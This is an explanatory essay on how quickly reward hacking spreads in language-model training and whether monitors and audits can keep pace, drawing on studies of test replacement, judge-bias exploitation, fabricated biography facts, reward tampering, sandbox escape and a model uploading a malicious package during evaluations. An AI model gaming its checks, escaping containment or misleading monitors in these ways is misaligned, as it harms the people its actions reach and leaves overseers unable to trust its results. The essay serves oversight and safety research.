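Suppose that cheating jumps from 1% of episodes to 5%, that a program labels every episode correctly, and that the developer accepts one false alarm per million episodes. Each cheat then adds 1.61 to the score, and each honest episode subtracts about 0.04. The alarm threshold is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. D is 0.0413, so the delay is about 335 episodes, or 1.3 batches of 256. This estimate is approximate, but a bound in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives an upper limit of 411 episodes for these numbers, which is still less than two batches.

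*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 runs, which averaged about 230 steps, 59,000 episodes and 28 GPU-hours. At one false alarm per million episodes, a developer would get only about one false alarm in 17 such runs. The delay in detection grows logarithmically as false alarms become rarer, so going from one per thousand episodes to one per million just doubles it. If the developer watched 100 kinds of misbehaviour at once and kept the same overall rate of false alarms, the delay would grow by about 112 episodes.

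The size of the jump matters far more, because the delay is inversely proportional to the divergence, as *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) notes. With the same false-alarm rate and perfect labels:

| Cheating jumps from 1% to | Evidence per episode (nats) | Episodes before the alarm | Batches of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.0011 | about 12,600 | 49 |
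| 2% | 0.0039 | about 3,500 | 14 |
| 5% | 0.041 | about 335 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 0.14 | about 96 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | about 9 | less than 0.1 |

Real detectors are slower than the theoretical minimum. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) applied the same theory to language models that start making things up partway through an answer. The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. At the false-alarm rate used, the best detectors caught fewer than a third of cases and took 11 to 13 tokens to do so. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin traced much of the shortfall to the detector's score, which captured only about 22% of the evidence in the data. A detector for cheating with the same weakness would need about 1,500 episodes, or six batches, to detect the jump from 1% to 5%. Imperfect labels also push the delay to about 1,500 episodes if the labeller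 catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest episodes.

The formula also assumes that episodes are independent, which is not quite true. A batch of 256 may hold 16 attempts at each of 16 puzzles, and a few of those puzzles could account for most of the cheats. But even if the true delay were ten times the ideal one, the alarm would come within about 13 training steps.

### Illustration (b): how long is there to respond?

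Cheating that spreads through training is more likely to grow gradually than to jump. A simple assumption is that the ratio of cheating episodes to honest ones (the odds of cheating) rises by the same factor at every training step. Suppose that factor is e^0.1, an increase of about 10.5% per step. If 1% of episodes are cheats at the start, the odds must grow 99-fold, from 1:99 to 1:1, before half of all episodes are cheats. That takes ln(99)/0.1, or about 46 steps.

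With steps of 55 seconds, close to the pace of the Qwen run, 46 steps take 42 minutes. With steps of 15 minutes, an assumed figure for a much larger model, they take 11 and a half hours. An ideal detector that knew what growth to expect would gather its 13.8 nats by about the twelfth step, when the model cheats in 3.2% of episodes. Suppose that a person then needs an hour to stop the run:

| | 55-second steps | 15-minute steps |
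|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds (3.2% cheating) | 11 minutes | 3 hours |
| Cheating reaches 50% | 42 minutes | 11.5 hours |
| Person stops the run | 1 hour 11 minutes | 4 hours |
| Cheating when the run stops | about 96% | about 5% |

Both columns describe the same model, loophole and detector, and differ only in how long each step takes. That difference determines whether a response that takes an hour comes early or far too late. The 50% mark is only a stand-in for the safety boundary.

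An observer in this example could also misjudge the time left. Over the first 12 steps, cheating rises by about 0.19 percentage points per step. Extending that line would put 50% about 250 steps away, but it is actually 34 steps away. The odds of cheating grow at a steady rate, but the share of episodes with cheating rises at an increasing rate, and a developer would probably plot the share. Spot checks can also fail badly, because a developer who tests a checkpoint every 50 steps might see 1% cheating at one test and well over half at the next.

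### Is fast drift harder to notice than slow drift?

If the growth in the second illustration were ten times slower, the odds would rise by a factor of e^0.01 per step, and cheating would take about 460 steps to reach 50%. The ideal detector would sound the alarm at about step 62, when the model cheats in 1.8% of episodes, leaving almost 400 steps before cheating reaches 50%. Slow drift takes longer to detect, but the model has changed less by the time of the alarm. That seems to contradict the history of the shuttle, where people missed slow changes and responded to sudden ones.

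The explanation is that this detector compares every batch with the original 1%, whereas the O-ring engineers judged each flight by other recent ones. If the detector also used a recent baseline, testing each batch only against the rate one step earlier, it would have gathered too little evidence by the time half of all episodes were cheats. It needs 13.8 nats, but would have gathered about 6 in the faster version of the example and less than one in the slower version. Even fast growth can go unnoticed when the baseline moves with the drift.

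Checkpoints solve this problem well because a developer can load the model as it was before training, give it today's tasks, and compare its results with the current model's. This also shows whether a rise in cheating comes from the model or from the tasks, since harder puzzles may lead any version of the model to cheat more. The same comparison was not possible for the engineers at a 1985 readiness review, who could not be asked to judge the seals as they would have in 1981.

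Krasnovsky's method keeps a fixed reference for the same reason, and records the latest movement separately. In one experiment, Krasnovsky gradually shifted computing time between the parts of a software system and ran two versions of a detector designed for small, slow changes. Both kept their original reference and detected all 250 shifts. The version that measured ratios between the parts was faster in 207 cases and warned about 50 seconds earlier on average, so the choice of measurement mattered even with a fixed reference. The experiment did not test whether the earlier warning would have prevented any harm.

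A saved baseline doesn't help with cheating that nobody can recognise. If the labels miss a new trick entirely, the measured rate stays the same, D is zero and no alarm is raised. This is a real possibility, because the developers of MiMo-V2.6 found many exploit paths only afterwards. Indirect signs may help. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists several for robots, such as frequent replanning and more frequent triggering of safety filters, which can show that a margin is shrinking before anything fails. In training, an unexplained jump in the score might be a similar warning sign.

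When a monitor can recognise the cheating, fast drift in training seems easier to notice than the slow drift that destroyed two shuttles, but harder to respond to in time. In the run with 55-second steps, the alarm came 31 minutes before cheating reached 50%, but the person needed an hour to respond. A program allowed to halt the run at the alarm would have stopped it with cheating at 3.2%.

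## How quickly does cheating take hold in a training run?

The faster cheating spreads during training, the less time a developer has to respond. Several groups have measured this speed by leaving a loophole in a training environment and counting the cheats at every step. They usually report the onset, the training step at which reward hacking passes a stated share of episodes. Each group chooses its own share, so their step counts are only roughly comparable.

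In the Qwen 3 4B runs with the replaceable `run_tests()` function, cheats first outnumbered correct answers after about 80 to 100 steps. By then the model had made 20,000 to 26,000 attempts, which took between 70 and 90 minutes.

The same researchers, Wong, Engels and Nanda, later ran a fuller set of experiments for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained the model in three environments, with 256 episodes per step and ten runs for each setting. The first was the coding environment, now with 400 steps. In the second, the model answers patients' medical questions. Each patient adds a leading question, and half of these suggest a wrong diagnosis. The model gets full reward for agreeing with a physician's answer and half reward for agreeing with the patient's mistake. In the third, the model writes one-paragraph biographies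 and is rewarded for the number of facts, the share that are true and the quality of the writing, with the number of facts counting double.

The model learned to cheat in all three tasks. It replaced tests in the coding runs, agreed with mistaken patients in the medical runs, and made up dates and prizes in the biographies. Over 200 steps, its score for detail in the biographies rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of its claims that a checker could confirm fell from 0.23 to 0.11. It began inventing details much earlier in training than it began replacing tests. The medical runs have no clear starting point for cheating because the model already agreed with some mistaken patients before training.

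### Competition from honest answers

Cheating took hold less often, and later, when the tasks were easier. On the standard coding puzzles, of which the untrained model solved about 20%, all ten runs ended in cheating. When Wong and colleagues used an easier set, of which it solved 49%, only six of ten runs ended in cheating, and it took hold about 70 steps later on average. They extended the easier runs to 800 steps and saw little change, which suggests that the easier puzzles did more than delay cheating.

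The scoring method helps explain this. A cheat scores highest, nearly four standard deviations above its group's average, when the other 15 attempts in the group all fail. If seven of the others solve the puzzle honestly, the cheat scores only one standard deviation above the average, and the update strengthens each honest answer as much as the cheat.

Wu and Tang (2026) tested this more directly in *From Rebound to Remedy* by giving two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, permission to rewrite the tests for their programming puzzles. In many attempts the models did so from the first step, but the rewritten tests still contained checks that their own code failed. By about step 10 the models had mostly gone back to trying to solve the puzzles. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that could not fail, and this approach soon dominated. The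 pattern appeared in all five repetitions with each model.

Phi-4-mini kept solving easier puzzles and never went back to cheating, but Llama did go back. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. The tighter the limit, the sooner cheating returned. The drop in cheating between steps 10 and 25 would have looked like a successful correction to anyone watching only the rate of cheating.

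Making a task easier seems to slow cheating only up to a point. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a research post by a company that hosts training runs, describes a model that wrote short texts under rules such as a fixed number of sentences. The model also earned a hidden reward for using the word "silver". When a text had to satisfy every rule to earn anything for the task, the word appeared in half of all texts by step 38. When the rules were so easy that the model already satisfied them, this took 47 to 51 steps. It took longest, 58 and 77 steps, when the model could gradually improve at the task. If every text already earns full marks, or none can earn any, the hidden word is the main remaining difference between high and low scores.

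### Forecasting the onset before training

Deng and colleagues tried to predict onset without running the training. They defined onset as the first step where at least half of the episodes were cheats. They trained two models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Their 325 runs contain over 19.3 million episodes and cover 33 recipes. A recipe is the starting model, the puzzles and their order, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

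Most runs used the `run_tests()` loophole, but with a broader definition of cheating than Wong and colleagues'. This definition includes failed attempts to rig the tests and correct answers that come with rigged tests. After the original Qwen runs, about 14% of the model's answers were correct but still replaced the test function, so the choice of definition can substantially change the measured rate of cheating.

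Their simulator, SimHack, ignores the billions of numbers inside the model and keeps track only of how likely each kind of answer is for each puzzle. It works as follows:

1. Sample 1,024 answers to each puzzle from the untrained model, and record the shares that are correct, cheating or neither.
2. Choose the puzzles that the recipe would use at the next step, and draw imaginary attempts at random from those shares.
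3. Compare the reward for each attempt with the average for its puzzle, as the real training method does.
4. Adjust the shares for every puzzle, including those outside the batch, since a cheat that succeeds on one puzzle can make cheating more likely on others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 to the end of the planned run, then start again with new random draws. A hundred such simulations give a range of likely onsets.

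The fourth step contains most of the mathematics. For each puzzle, let x be the change that training has made so far to the logarithm of the odds of cheating, as against failing honestly. Leaving out some smoothing between steps, the update is:

x_new = x + η(Ax + b)

η follows the learning rate, b is the push from the latest batch, and A strengthens or weakens the change that has already happened. If A were zero and b constant, the odds would grow by the same factor at every step. In the simulator, A and b depend on which cheats and correct answers turn up in the batch. Deng and colleagues estimated how strong this dependence is by fitting the simulator to a few real runs.

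They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model with a single recipe, then predicted eight recipes for the larger model, which is almost seven times the size. On average, the predicted median onset was off by 11.3%. For comparison, they estimated each median from five real runs of the same recipe, and those estimates were off by 23.5%. The five runs differed only in their random seeds, so the 23.5% error reflects how much onset depends on luck.

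The 11.3% average error slightly overstates the simulator's accuracy. One of the eight recipes had a lower learning rate, and both methods predicted its onset with zero error. This is probably because the typical run never reached 50% cheating, and Deng and colleagues assign such runs an onset at the last step. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the other method, so the simulator still does about twice as well.

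Forecasting with the simulator also takes little compute. The ten small runs used about 133 GPU-hours, and a single run of the larger model averages 49. But a developer needs some earlier runs in the same environment and a detector that recognises the cheat, so the simulator cannot forecast a cheat that nobody has noticed.

### Why the starting rate does not settle the matter

It seems natural to expect that a model which cheats more often before training will reach onset sooner. Prime Intellect found roughly this in a simple case. It asked Llama 3.2 1B for a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word, using a different word in each run:

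| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Even "Tuesday", which has little to do with ancient forests, had reached 47.7% by step 100. The lowest starting rates are imprecise because they match counts of just one, two and three stories in 640. But the general pattern is clear and suggests that a cheat can take over even if it is very rare at the start.

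Deng and colleagues found that a higher starting rate of cheating does not always lead to earlier onset when other conditions vary. In their runs, a model with a higher starting rate could take much longer to reach onset than one that hardly cheated at first. The same starting model could also reach onset at very different times under different training recipes.

The most common cheat at the start of training may not be the one that comes to dominate. In a second environment, the model could earn full reward by passing only the example tests printed in the prompt. Early on, most answers that passed only those tests were genuine but faulty programs, and few had the expected outputs written directly into the code. Yet these hard-coded answers came to dominate training. The simulator identified puzzles where a hard-coded answer did the most to spread cheating to other puzzles, which a count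 of early cheats would not have identified.

Chance matters most when cheats are rare. If 0.16% of stories contain the rewarded word at the start of training, only about 18% of batches of 128 stories include at least one. The other batches contain no cheating to reinforce, so cheating can take hold at very different times in two runs with the same starting rate.

This also helps explain why more episodes per puzzle bring onset forward. Suppose each attempt has a small chance p of cheating, and every honest attempt fails. With n attempts, a cheat turns up about np of the time. It then scores √(n − 1) standard deviations above the average, but it is only one of n attempts contributing to the update. Multiplying these together gives an average push of:

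p√(n − 1)

Going from 16 attempts to 64, the range in the experiments, about doubles the push per step but uses four times as many episodes per step. By this simplified calculation, cheating would start after fewer steps but more episodes.

The first cheats can also come from earlier training. In *Countdown-Code*, only two of eight ready-made models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the others on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only examples that passed the tests, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Most of the larger models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning but learned to do so within 100 steps, though Llama 3.1 8B did not. In a separate experiment with three smaller models, raising the share of cheating examples from 5% to 10% or 20% made cheating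 start earlier, with the total number of examples held constant.

### How reordering the puzzles delayed onset

If the training recipe affects when cheating takes hold, developers can choose one that delays it. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to screen different orders for the same puzzles, and selected four promising ones that they had designed by hand. They then ran the training with these and with four ordinary orders: random, easiest first, puzzles that most invite cheating first, and those puzzles last. Onset came 96.6% later on average with the selected orders, so the model trained for nearly twice as many steps before cheating became dominant. It also produced 4.7% more correct, honest answers before onset.

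Starting with the easiest puzzles is common, but it made cheating begin earlier than many of the other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard puzzles then come later, when honest answers are too rare to compete with cheats the model has already found. This explanation fits well with the experiments on task difficulty.

Nearly doubling the time to onset roughly halves the average speed of drift, without anyone having to respond faster. But the selected orders only delay cheating and don't prevent it, because the loophole is still there.

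### When the judge is another model

Developers cannot score essays or medical advice by running tests, so they often have another language model grade each answer against a written rubric. This judge model may have biases that the model in training can exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted one known bias at a time in the grading. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added a bonus if the answer contained certain words, followed a certain format, included phrases of blessing or praised itself.

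They trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks, one for following instructions and one for medical questions, which gave eight combinations. They defined onset as the point when the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers that use the shortcut had each passed a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the onset that came up most often.

On the instruction tasks, the model learned to exploit the bias for certain words by step 116, the format bias by step 301 and the self-praise bias by step 478. On the medical questions, it began exploiting three biases at steps 68, 91 and 460. It did not exploit the bias for phrases of blessing in the instruction tasks or the format bias in the medical questions.

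Wang and colleagues traced much of the difference to the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. They measured whether answers with the rewarded feature also tended to be good answers. In the three runs where hacking began early, at steps 68, 91 and 116, the odds of finding the feature in a good answer were 0.91 to 1.09 times the odds of finding it in a poor one. In the two runs where hacking began latest, the ratio was only a little over half. A feature that often appears in good answers gets reinforced along with them, while self-praise has to spread mostly through the bonus. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on six runs.

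A model that finds a bias quickly does not always exploit it quickly. Use of the shortcut grew by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset in every run except the one with the format bias. The model could produce that format only 66% of the time even when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

### Does wider misbehaviour arrive with the cheating?

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learn to cheat in training can also develop much worse behaviour. They used coding environments from Anthropic's production training and told the models about certain cheats beforehand, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents. One cheat was to end the program with a success code before the tests could run. Models that learned to cheat also showed misaligned behaviour in evaluations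 unrelated to coding.

If this happens generally, the onset of cheating is also a warning about behaviour that the environment does not score. But independent evidence is mixed. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. When the prompt described the cheats and included a request not to use them, all four models still learned to cheat under most settings. When the models' only information about the cheats came from synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to use them but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

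The wider misalignment was much less consistent. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials after one training run and in 39% after another that differed only in its random seed. Its rates on three other tests were 10% or lower. Olmo models trained without the loopholes also drifted slightly toward misalignment in some cases, which makes the effect of cheating harder to isolate. The synthetic documents raised two models' misalignment scores before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their own models.

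Golechha and colleagues could not use Anthropic's models or environments, so their result does not refute the original, but it suggests that cheating is much easier to reproduce than the broader change in behaviour. Telling a model during training that it is allowed to cheat, a method called inoculation prompting, seems to weaken the link between the two, so how a developer frames the cheating may matter too.

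### Is onset gradual or abrupt?

Cheating usually stays flat for a long stretch and then rises steeply. In the "silver" experiment, the share of texts containing the word stayed close to zero, then rose to about half in roughly 20 steps. Rewards within each group of attempts varied most when between 34% and 58% of texts contained the word, which is also when the training signal was strongest. Growth then slowed because nearly every attempt used the word, leaving little to reinforce.

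If the odds of cheating grew at a constant percentage rate, the curve would have much the same shape. Starting from 0.09%, the model would stay below 1% for the first third of the time it took to reach 50%, although the odds would have grown about tenfold by then.

For the rubric experiments, Wang and colleagues report the earliest and latest onset of cheating under 12 pairs of thresholds, and the gap between the two is a useful measure of how abruptly it took hold. In four of the six runs the gap was between 4 and 14 steps, so the choice of thresholds hardly mattered. It was 46 steps in one of the word-based runs and 142 in the format-bias run. Wang and colleagues describe the process as gradual, which is clearly true of those last two runs.

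A model's behaviour may also start to change before cheating visibly rises. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with weak tests and hid a fuller set from it. The model's share of fully correct answers peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%, while cheating climbed to about 65% over the last 60 steps. Between the peak and those last 60 steps, more of its programs passed the weak tests but only some of the fuller set.

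Beigi and colleagues also asked saved checkpoints whether fixed answers solved the task, whether they would pass the tests, and what the tests failed to check. Other models graded the replies. The model first got better at judging whether an answer was correct, then at predicting whether it would pass, and finally at reasoning about exploits. All three scores rose before cheating became sustained. They also helped predict which checkpoints would later cheat heavily, adding information beyond the current rate of cheating.

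The older source for sudden transitions, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), compares models of different sizes rather than stages of a training run. The researchers trained systems with nine faulty reward functions, in settings that included traffic control, a simulated epidemic and an Atari game. In four of the nine cases, behaviour changed sharply between smaller and larger models. For example, a system that controlled one car was supposed to shorten journeys but was rewarded for high average speed. The smaller models merged onto the motorway, while the larger ones stopped on the slip road, which kept the other traffic fast but left their own passengers stranded.

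The sharp transitions that Pan and colleagues found do not show that a single model changes suddenly from one training step to the next. They varied the length of training in one Atari experiment, and the true score at first rose along with the faulty one, then fell as training continued. The transitions are more relevant to a developer who has tested an environment with one model and then uses it to train a larger one.

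A rise over 20 steps may or may not seem abrupt to the people in charge, depending on how long each step takes. Prime Intellect's 100-step runs took less than half an hour, so the rise lasted about six minutes. If each step took 15 minutes, it would last five hours.

### From small models to frontier runs

Most of these measurements come from models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, in environments where the researchers knew about the loophole. Cheating might well spread more slowly in an ordinary frontier run. The `run_tests()` trick works on every puzzle, so what the model learns from one success applies immediately to all the others. A frontier developer may use many environments with different flaws, so a trick learned in one may not work in the next.

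EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, a post by an AI research group, describes a test closer to that situation, with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models do not readily transfer a tendency to cheat from one coding problem to another. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did so much more readily in the group's fine-tuning experiments. The fast onset of cheating in Qwen 3 4B may therefore be largely due to having a single trick that always works.

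Other differences suggest the opposite. More capable models may find exploits that small ones cannot, as the motorway example suggests. Frontier tasks are often so hard that honest success is rare, which removes the competition that slows cheating. Frontier runs can also be much longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and even the latest onset in the rubric experiments, at step 478, would fall within the first 5% of that. Wong and colleagues and Deng and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so their runs provide little evidence about exploits that take planning.

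Cheating arises in frontier training without anyone planting it. MiMo-V2.6's developers found it in their runs, and OpenAI has reported rising rates of out-of-bounds behaviour during one of its training runs. So the general pattern, in which a model finds a rare shortcut and training amplifies it, very likely carries over to frontier models. The step counts are much less certain, because they differ by a factor of seven even among the biases planted in a single small model. If the range of 68 to 478 steps carried over to a run with 15-minute steps, onset would come between 17 hours and five days after the start.

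## What happens to audits when training moves faster than review?

An auditor can examine the environments an AI system will train in, the checkpoints saved during a run, or the finished model. The timing of the audit matters because a model's weights change only during training.

| What auditors examine | When | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments | Before a run, and again during it | Exploits that nobody thinks of until a model finds them |
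| Checkpoints | During the run | Changes between checks, and behaviour that the tests don't provoke |
| Finished model | After training, before release | Harm that the model has already done in training or testing |

Only an audit of a run in progress has to keep pace with training. A model doesn't train on an environment that is still awaiting approval, so a slow review delays the developer but doesn't allow any drift. A finished model has stopped changing, and the developer can hold it back until the auditors are satisfied. All this assumes that developers wait for their reviewers, and in the spring of 2026 Anthropic's reviewers fell behind.

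### Anthropic's backlog and the April freeze

Anthropic has been building tools to monitor training since its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model, whose reward hacking it noticed only late in the run. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how a handful of classifiers grew into an automated review of every training environment, before and during each run. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were producing environments faster than the system could vet them. The system could flag a suspicious environment by itself, but a person had to decide what to do about it. Reward hacks and misconfigurations began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them.

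A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer adds 500 environments a week, monitors flag a tenth of them, and reviewers can settle 40 cases a week. The backlog grows by 10 cases a week, so after 12 weeks a newly flagged environment waits three weeks for a decision. If the developer doubles production, the backlog grows by 60 cases a week, and the wait after 12 weeks is 18 weeks. Even a three-week wait is too long if flagged environments stay in use, because cheating could become established within days.

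In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the software that runs them, and every environment and reward now has to meet an agreed specification. The employees responsible for each environment tested and repaired it, and repaired environments had to be recertified before being used in another run. During the freeze the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

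The freeze worked by stopping new cases from coming in, which is probably the quickest way to clear a queue when people are the bottleneck. It did not fix the reviewers' errors. Anthropic found that they had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

Reviewers can easily dismiss a correct flag by mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and the monitor flags 90 of them along with 90 sound ones. Half of the flags are false, and a reviewer working through a long queue gets used to dismissing flags. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one real flag in five, they miss 18 flawed environments, on top of the 10 that the monitor missed. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, and acknowledges that some flawed environments still escape detection.

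It is hard to know how much damage the remaining flaws do, but the *Countdown-Code* experiments suggest that even a small share of cheating examples can prepare a model to cheat later.

### The scoring error that nobody noticed

Anthropic also found that in some runs it had trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. Developers try to hide this reasoning from the program that assigns rewards, because a model that loses reward for writing "I'll fake the tests" can learn to leave out the remark and still fake the tests. Auditors who rely on the model's reasoning then have less reason to trust it.

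An error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety group Redwood Research. The same error had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed reasoning in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that after noticing this smaller error, Anthropic should have reworked its process so that nothing similar could happen again. The problem continued in later models. The brokerage site Webull reported that Anthropic estimated at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 leaked reasoning into the reward, and that it aimed to get the share below 0.1%.

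Redwood Research thinks that somebody who inspected 100 random samples of the scoring program's input would probably have caught the larger error, provided they knew to look for it. Simple probability supports this:

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
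| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

Auditors have to sample from the whole training mix. The larger error affected only computer tasks with a graphical interface, office work and a few science and engineering environments, so an auditor who looked only at ordinary programming tasks would have missed it. For rarer errors, Redwood Research suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and checks whether the reward changes.

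Redwood Research estimates that one person should have been able to notice the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process for catching such environments before training would have taken a couple of weeks. It speculates that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking that all of them hid the reasoning. The error stayed in place while Anthropic trained one model after another, and nobody made a fairly quick check. If Redwood's speculation is right, this happened because nobody was responsible for the check, rather than because training moved too fast to audit.

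Redwood Research calls the failure directly harmful because it makes a model's written reasoning less reliable evidence of whether the model intends to misbehave. It thinks the consequences are limited for now, since current models aren't very dangerous and Anthropic's arguments that they are safe don't depend much on readable reasoning. One of its researchers also suspects that other features of Anthropic's training do more than this failure to make the reasoning less revealing.

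Anthropic uses classifiers, a safeguard separate from training, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in this protection from May 2025 to April 2026. An annual audit would have had a good chance of finding a gap that long if it had included the right check, so speed cannot explain the failure.

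### Does an audit that arrives in time see the problem?

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had deliberately created a model that hacks rewards. It trained an Opus-class model, one of its large general-purpose models, on 80 real environments. Models had already hacked some of these in real training runs, and reviewers had found the others hackable.

The resulting model was strongly motivated to score well and willing to do potentially harmful things to achieve that. In simulations it broke out of its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain it, and attacked simulated systems belonging to its developer and to other companies. It also tampered with its own reward function and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models,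 and none of them misbehaved to the same degree.

Anthropic's automated alignment audit did not detect this. The overall score improved slightly, from 4.34 to 4.20 (lower is better). The model acted normally in most situations but behaved differently when it could win a reward. For example, when a task was impossible to do honestly, its rate of hacking rose from 37% to 97%. An audit of mostly ordinary situations would rarely create those conditions, and an average over all of them would hide the few where the model behaved badly.

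The experiment probably exaggerates the risk from a normal run. All 80 of its environments were hackable, whereas Anthropic flagged somewhat over 10% of its production mix, including tasks that were merely broken. Anthropic credits its spring clean-up with keeping its production models from developing similar behaviour. That is plausible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly, because it doesn't show how much bad behaviour a small share of hackable environments would produce. It does show that a reassuring average from an automated audit is weak evidence of safety.

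On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside partner had built the exercises and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the models were told in their prompts that they had no connection. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.

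Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) states that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The auditors had never tried an exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Once Anthropic built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did similar things about 30% of the time. A test that produces failures 80% of the time takes very little time to run. The auditors hadn't thought of it, and a longer deadline might not have changed that.

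Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that watch a model live and block its actions reliably caught them. Those that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had wrongly concluded that the internet it could reach was simulated, and the monitor accepted this, which can happen even when a monitor is fast enough.

Developers have an advantage over airline inspectors because they can reread almost everything. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found the three incidents it disclosed in July. That search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while gathering material for an outside reviewer. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, more than any human team could have read. It had Claude review the 9.2 million that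 looked relevant and found nothing else as serious.

But nobody noticed the January incident for about seven months, and Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a breach by its own models. Until then, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. It had focused its monitoring on training and the internal use of agents, and the largest gap was in third-party evaluations.

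### Outside reviewers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk assessments. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May 2026, examines the company's February report. METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Anthropic had been training a stronger model, Mythos Preview, since at least February.

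The next round took about as long. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. METR's review of its chapter on misalignment followed on 20 October, 97 days after that period ended. At 15 minutes per step, a developer could run about 9,300 training steps in that time, nearly as many as in all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public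 version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A delay of three months matters less for some of these findings than for others. A verdict on a particular model loses most of its value when the developer replaces that model, but a finding that the monitoring is weak stays useful until somebody improves it. This is a good reason to audit a whole company at intervals, as METR did in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that the four companies were using internally over one month. An assessment like this can cover models that never get a pre-release audit because the developer doesn't plan to release them. One such model is Anthropic's "Model 2", which the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and for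 internal use only.

Delay matters a great deal when a threshold is meant to give early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found that the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold in July, nearly four months before the review came out.

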